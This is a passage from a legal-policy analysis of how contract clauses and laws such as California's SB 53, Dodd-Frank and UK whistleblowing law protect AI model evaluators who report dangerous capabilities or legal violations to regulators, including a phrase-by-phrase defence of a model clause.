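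Clause A permits the letter to the attorney general about the broken framework, because breaking the framework violates SB 53 and "a possible legal violation" includes a violation of state law. KBR's passage covers only "federal law or regulation", so if the evaluator's contract used it, sending this letter would breach the clause. So would sending a letter to the SEC or the Commerce center about the same shortened test. SB 53 would override the clause in all three cases, but the evaluator would have to know that to rely on it.

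Whether SB 53 protects the evaluator's letter to the Commerce center about the lawful danger depends on what kind of weapon the model helps to build. Clause A forbids the letter, but SB 53 protects it anyway because biological weapons are on the statute's list. LawAI thought the bill, as it stood before enactment, would probably not protect someone who reported a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The final definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention conventional explosives either, so for such a model the "yes" in the second table would probably become "no". Clause C would still permit the letter.

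The evaluator may also send the biological-weapons results to the SEC, because SB 53 protects warnings to "a federal authority". The SEC could do little with them, though, unless the company had also misled investors. SB 53 does not protect a letter to the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff test models for such dangers. The evaluator should therefore choose a recipient that the law covers, then check whether that recipient can act or knows someone who can.

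Both tables list the letter to the EU AI Office about the broken framework as "unclear". The contract question is whether "a government agency" includes a foreign or EU body. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code raises almost the same question with "a government or law enforcement agency", but a court could answer the two differently. Meta's Code applies to its subsidiaries worldwide, including one in Ireland, where staff would naturally take "a government agency" to include an Irish one. The Code also limits a neighboring exception, on discussing pay and working conditions, to the United States, but sets no such limit on reports to agencies. These are good arguments for reading Meta's Code broadly, but they are weaker for Clause A, which is in a contract signed in San Francisco, and irrelevant to the statute.

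### The same evaluator in London

If the evaluator had the same evidence and the same clauses but worked in the company's London office, they would lose most of the legal support behind the "yes" cells in the second table. California's statutes probably don't protect work done entirely in Britain, and a federal appeals court held in *Liu v. Siemens* (2014) that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation doesn't apply abroad.

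Under British law, every cell in the second table changes to "yes, on conditions". Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act covers the subjects of all three reports, including the danger that breaks no law. But all five authorities count as "anyone else" under the act, unless the government has added the Institute to its list of prescribed persons. A report to them is therefore protected only if it meets the conditions of section 43G or 43H, which require, among other things, that making the report be reasonable and that it not be made for personal gain.

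The letters to the EU AI Office and the Institute are safer to send than they were in San Francisco, while the letters to American authorities are riskier. A tribunal would ask whether the recipient was a sensible choice. It would be easy to defend reporting a dangerous capability to the Institute, or a breach of SB 53 to California's attorney general, but harder to explain why the SEC needed the biological-weapons results.

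The ban on personal gain is a particular problem for the letter about misled investors, because the SEC might pay an award for it. The act disregards rewards payable under "any enactment", but a company could argue that this means only British legislation. A London evaluator who hopes for an SEC award would benefit from legal advice before writing the letter.

Clause C could improve the evaluator's position in law as well as under the contract, because section 43C treats a report made under an employer-authorized procedure as a report to the employer. A clause that only permits reports may not be a "procedure", so the developer should put the same list of authorities in its UK whistleblowing procedure. The evaluator could then send any of the fifteen letters without meeting the stricter conditions.

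### Clause C phrase by phrase

Most of Clause C corrects a defect that an agency has already penalized or that has appeared in the tests above.

| Words in Clause C | Defect they remove |
| --- | --- |
| "this or any other agreement or policy" | A restrictive document beside a permissive one, as at D. E. Shaw and Guggenheim |
| "contractors or outside testers" | Old restrictions left in consultants' contracts, as at AppFolio |
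| "any law" | KBR's limit to federal law |
| "whether or not the danger breaks a law" | Clause A's ban on reporting lawful dangers |
| "without being asked" | Permission only to answer questions, as at J.P. Morgan |
| "without telling the Company before or afterwards" | Notice requirements, as at BlueLinx and Activision Blizzard |
| "keep any award" | Award waivers, as at Health Net and Foot Locker |
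| "will not ask whether they have reported" | Statements that no complaint exists, as at CBRE and Two Sigma |
| "withhold pay or equity" | Forfeiture of shares for a breach, as in Alphabet's stock agreement |
| "the EU AI Office; the UK AI Security Institute" | Doubt about whether "a government agency" can be foreign |
| "any body that takes over their work" | Names that go out of date, as the Commerce center's has |

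The phrase "a serious danger" deliberately has no threshold. If the clause used SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the evaluator would have to estimate deaths, and LawAI's explosives example would probably be excluded again. The words "reasonably believe" protect people who make an honest mistake, but not those who make accusations with no basis.

The sentence on awards doesn't affect the company's ordinary release of claims, so a departing evaluator can still give up a claim for unpaid bonuses or discrimination in return for severance. Practical Law notes that an employer may be able to require staff to waive damages for released claims, as long as the waiver excludes whistleblower awards. It also lists non-disparagement terms that cover communications with regulators among the terms the SEC has acted against. Clause C addresses such terms by overriding "any other agreement".

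The SEC has approved part of the language on money. One exception listed in Regulatory and Compliance lets employees give agencies confidential information without risking "liquidated damages or other financial penalties". Clause C adds equity because most of the money for many AI staff is in equity.

The promise not to dismiss anyone goes further than the SEC's settlements require of an exception. It would let the San Francisco evaluator sue for breach of contract if dismissed for writing to the EU AI Office or the Institute, neither of which has a "yes" in the second table. This protection is weaker than a good statute's, because the evaluator would have to prove the reason for the dismissal and might recover only lost pay. It is still better than nothing, and a company that is sincere about open dialogue should find the promise easy to make.

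The clause also reduces the trade secret problem. The federal immunity doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, but trade secret law generally forbids only disclosure without the owner's consent, which this clause gives in writing.

Naming outside testers in the exception may not be enough to protect the staff of an evaluation firm. Their contracts are with the firm, not the developer, and may contain a separate confidentiality clause. The developer's contract with the firm should therefore require the firm to give its staff the same exception.

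### Security-sensitive details

The strongest objection to Clause C is that a warning about a weapon can reveal part of how to make it. The clause's last paragraph is meant to prevent this by restricting only the most dangerous material. The evaluator can tell the attorney general in an ordinary letter what the model helped with, how it scored and when the company plans to release it, but can send the prompts and answers only through a secure channel.

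Not every listed authority has such a channel. The Commerce center doesn't list one for company insiders, so until the center set one up, the clause would keep the hazardous instructions from the office best able to judge them. LawAI suggested that a reporting office should already have experience handling AI security information, and thought the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security might be the natural choice. A developer could help by agreeing on a channel with the center in advance.

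The company could also abuse the limit. Meta's Code tells staff who are unsure whether something is confidential to assume that it is and ask the legal department. If Clause C worked that way, managers could label a whole test report hazardous, and the evaluator would again have to ask for permission. The clause therefore describes the restricted content and doesn't depend on the company's labels. It should probably also state that someone who includes a hazardous passage by honest mistake keeps the clause's protection for the rest of the report.

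The exemption for the SEC and the CFTC exists because their rules forbid any action to impede a report. A contract that required an employee to leave certain documents out of a report on securities fraud could violate the SEC's rule, even if the reason was sensible. The exemption adds little risk, since a report about investor fraud rarely needs to include instructions for making a weapon.

Clause C gives only the company's permission. Export controls and rules on classified information still apply, and the company can't waive duties it owes to others. If the test data include a hospital's records, the evaluator should leave them out unless the report can't be understood without them.

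### Hostile governments and outdated lists

An exception for reports to any government would let an employee send evidence of a dangerous capability to a hostile intelligence service. Clause C avoids this by naming its foreign recipients, including the EU AI Office. Clause A is riskier because, if "a government agency" is read to include EU agencies, it is hard to justify excluding Russian ones. A developer worried about hostile governments therefore has a reason to prefer Clause C.

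Friendly governments may also want a dangerous capability for themselves. A report meant to warn a safety agency that a model is unusually good at cyberattacks could also interest an official who plans such attacks. A contract can't do much about this, but the evaluator can reduce the risk by choosing a recipient whose job is safety and by leaving out the method.

Clause C's list of named bodies also omits some that should be there, including national authorities in EU countries, although the Whistleblower Directive protects many reports to them, and AI safety institutes in countries such as Japan and Canada. The simplest fix is to add "any authority to which the law of the country where the person works protects a report". This has the usual weakness of general savings wording, but it only adds to a list that is already clear.

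The phrase "any body that takes over their work" covers renamed offices but not new ones. A developer could keep the list of authorities in a published policy and update it every year, as long as the contract lets it add authorities but not remove them. Otherwise, it could remove the EU AI Office shortly after a report that embarrassed it.

### Narrower designs

A company that finds Clause C too broad could keep its rule for reporting violations of law, but require reports of dangers that break no law to go to one secure office first. This would reduce the number of copies of a dangerous finding. The evaluator could write to the other authorities if the office didn't respond within a few days, or at once if the company planned to release the model before then.

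Another design would require the evaluator to give the material to a lawyer, who would remove hazardous details before sending the report on. Clause C lets the evaluator report to a lawyer, but the developer would have to change the clause's last paragraph to let the lawyer see those details. Compulsory review would also prevent anyone who can't afford a lawyer from giving a warning, unless the developer paid for independent lawyers it didn't choose.

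Companies may be most tempted to require an internal report first, which many whistleblowers make anyway. AIWI cites figures suggesting that about 75 percent of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had first reported internally, as had 95 percent of those in the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, and an employer can hardly punish someone it hasn't identified, so the second figure doesn't mean that internal reports nearly always lead to retaliation. But because an internal report can identify the whistleblower to the employer, requiring one amounts to requiring prior notice. This would bring back the main defect of Clause B, and the SEC would object if the requirement covered reports about securities.

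The limit on weights and hazardous instructions involves the smallest tradeoff of these designs. It keeps confidential the material that could do the most harm if misused and still lets the evaluator send a useful warning before the release.
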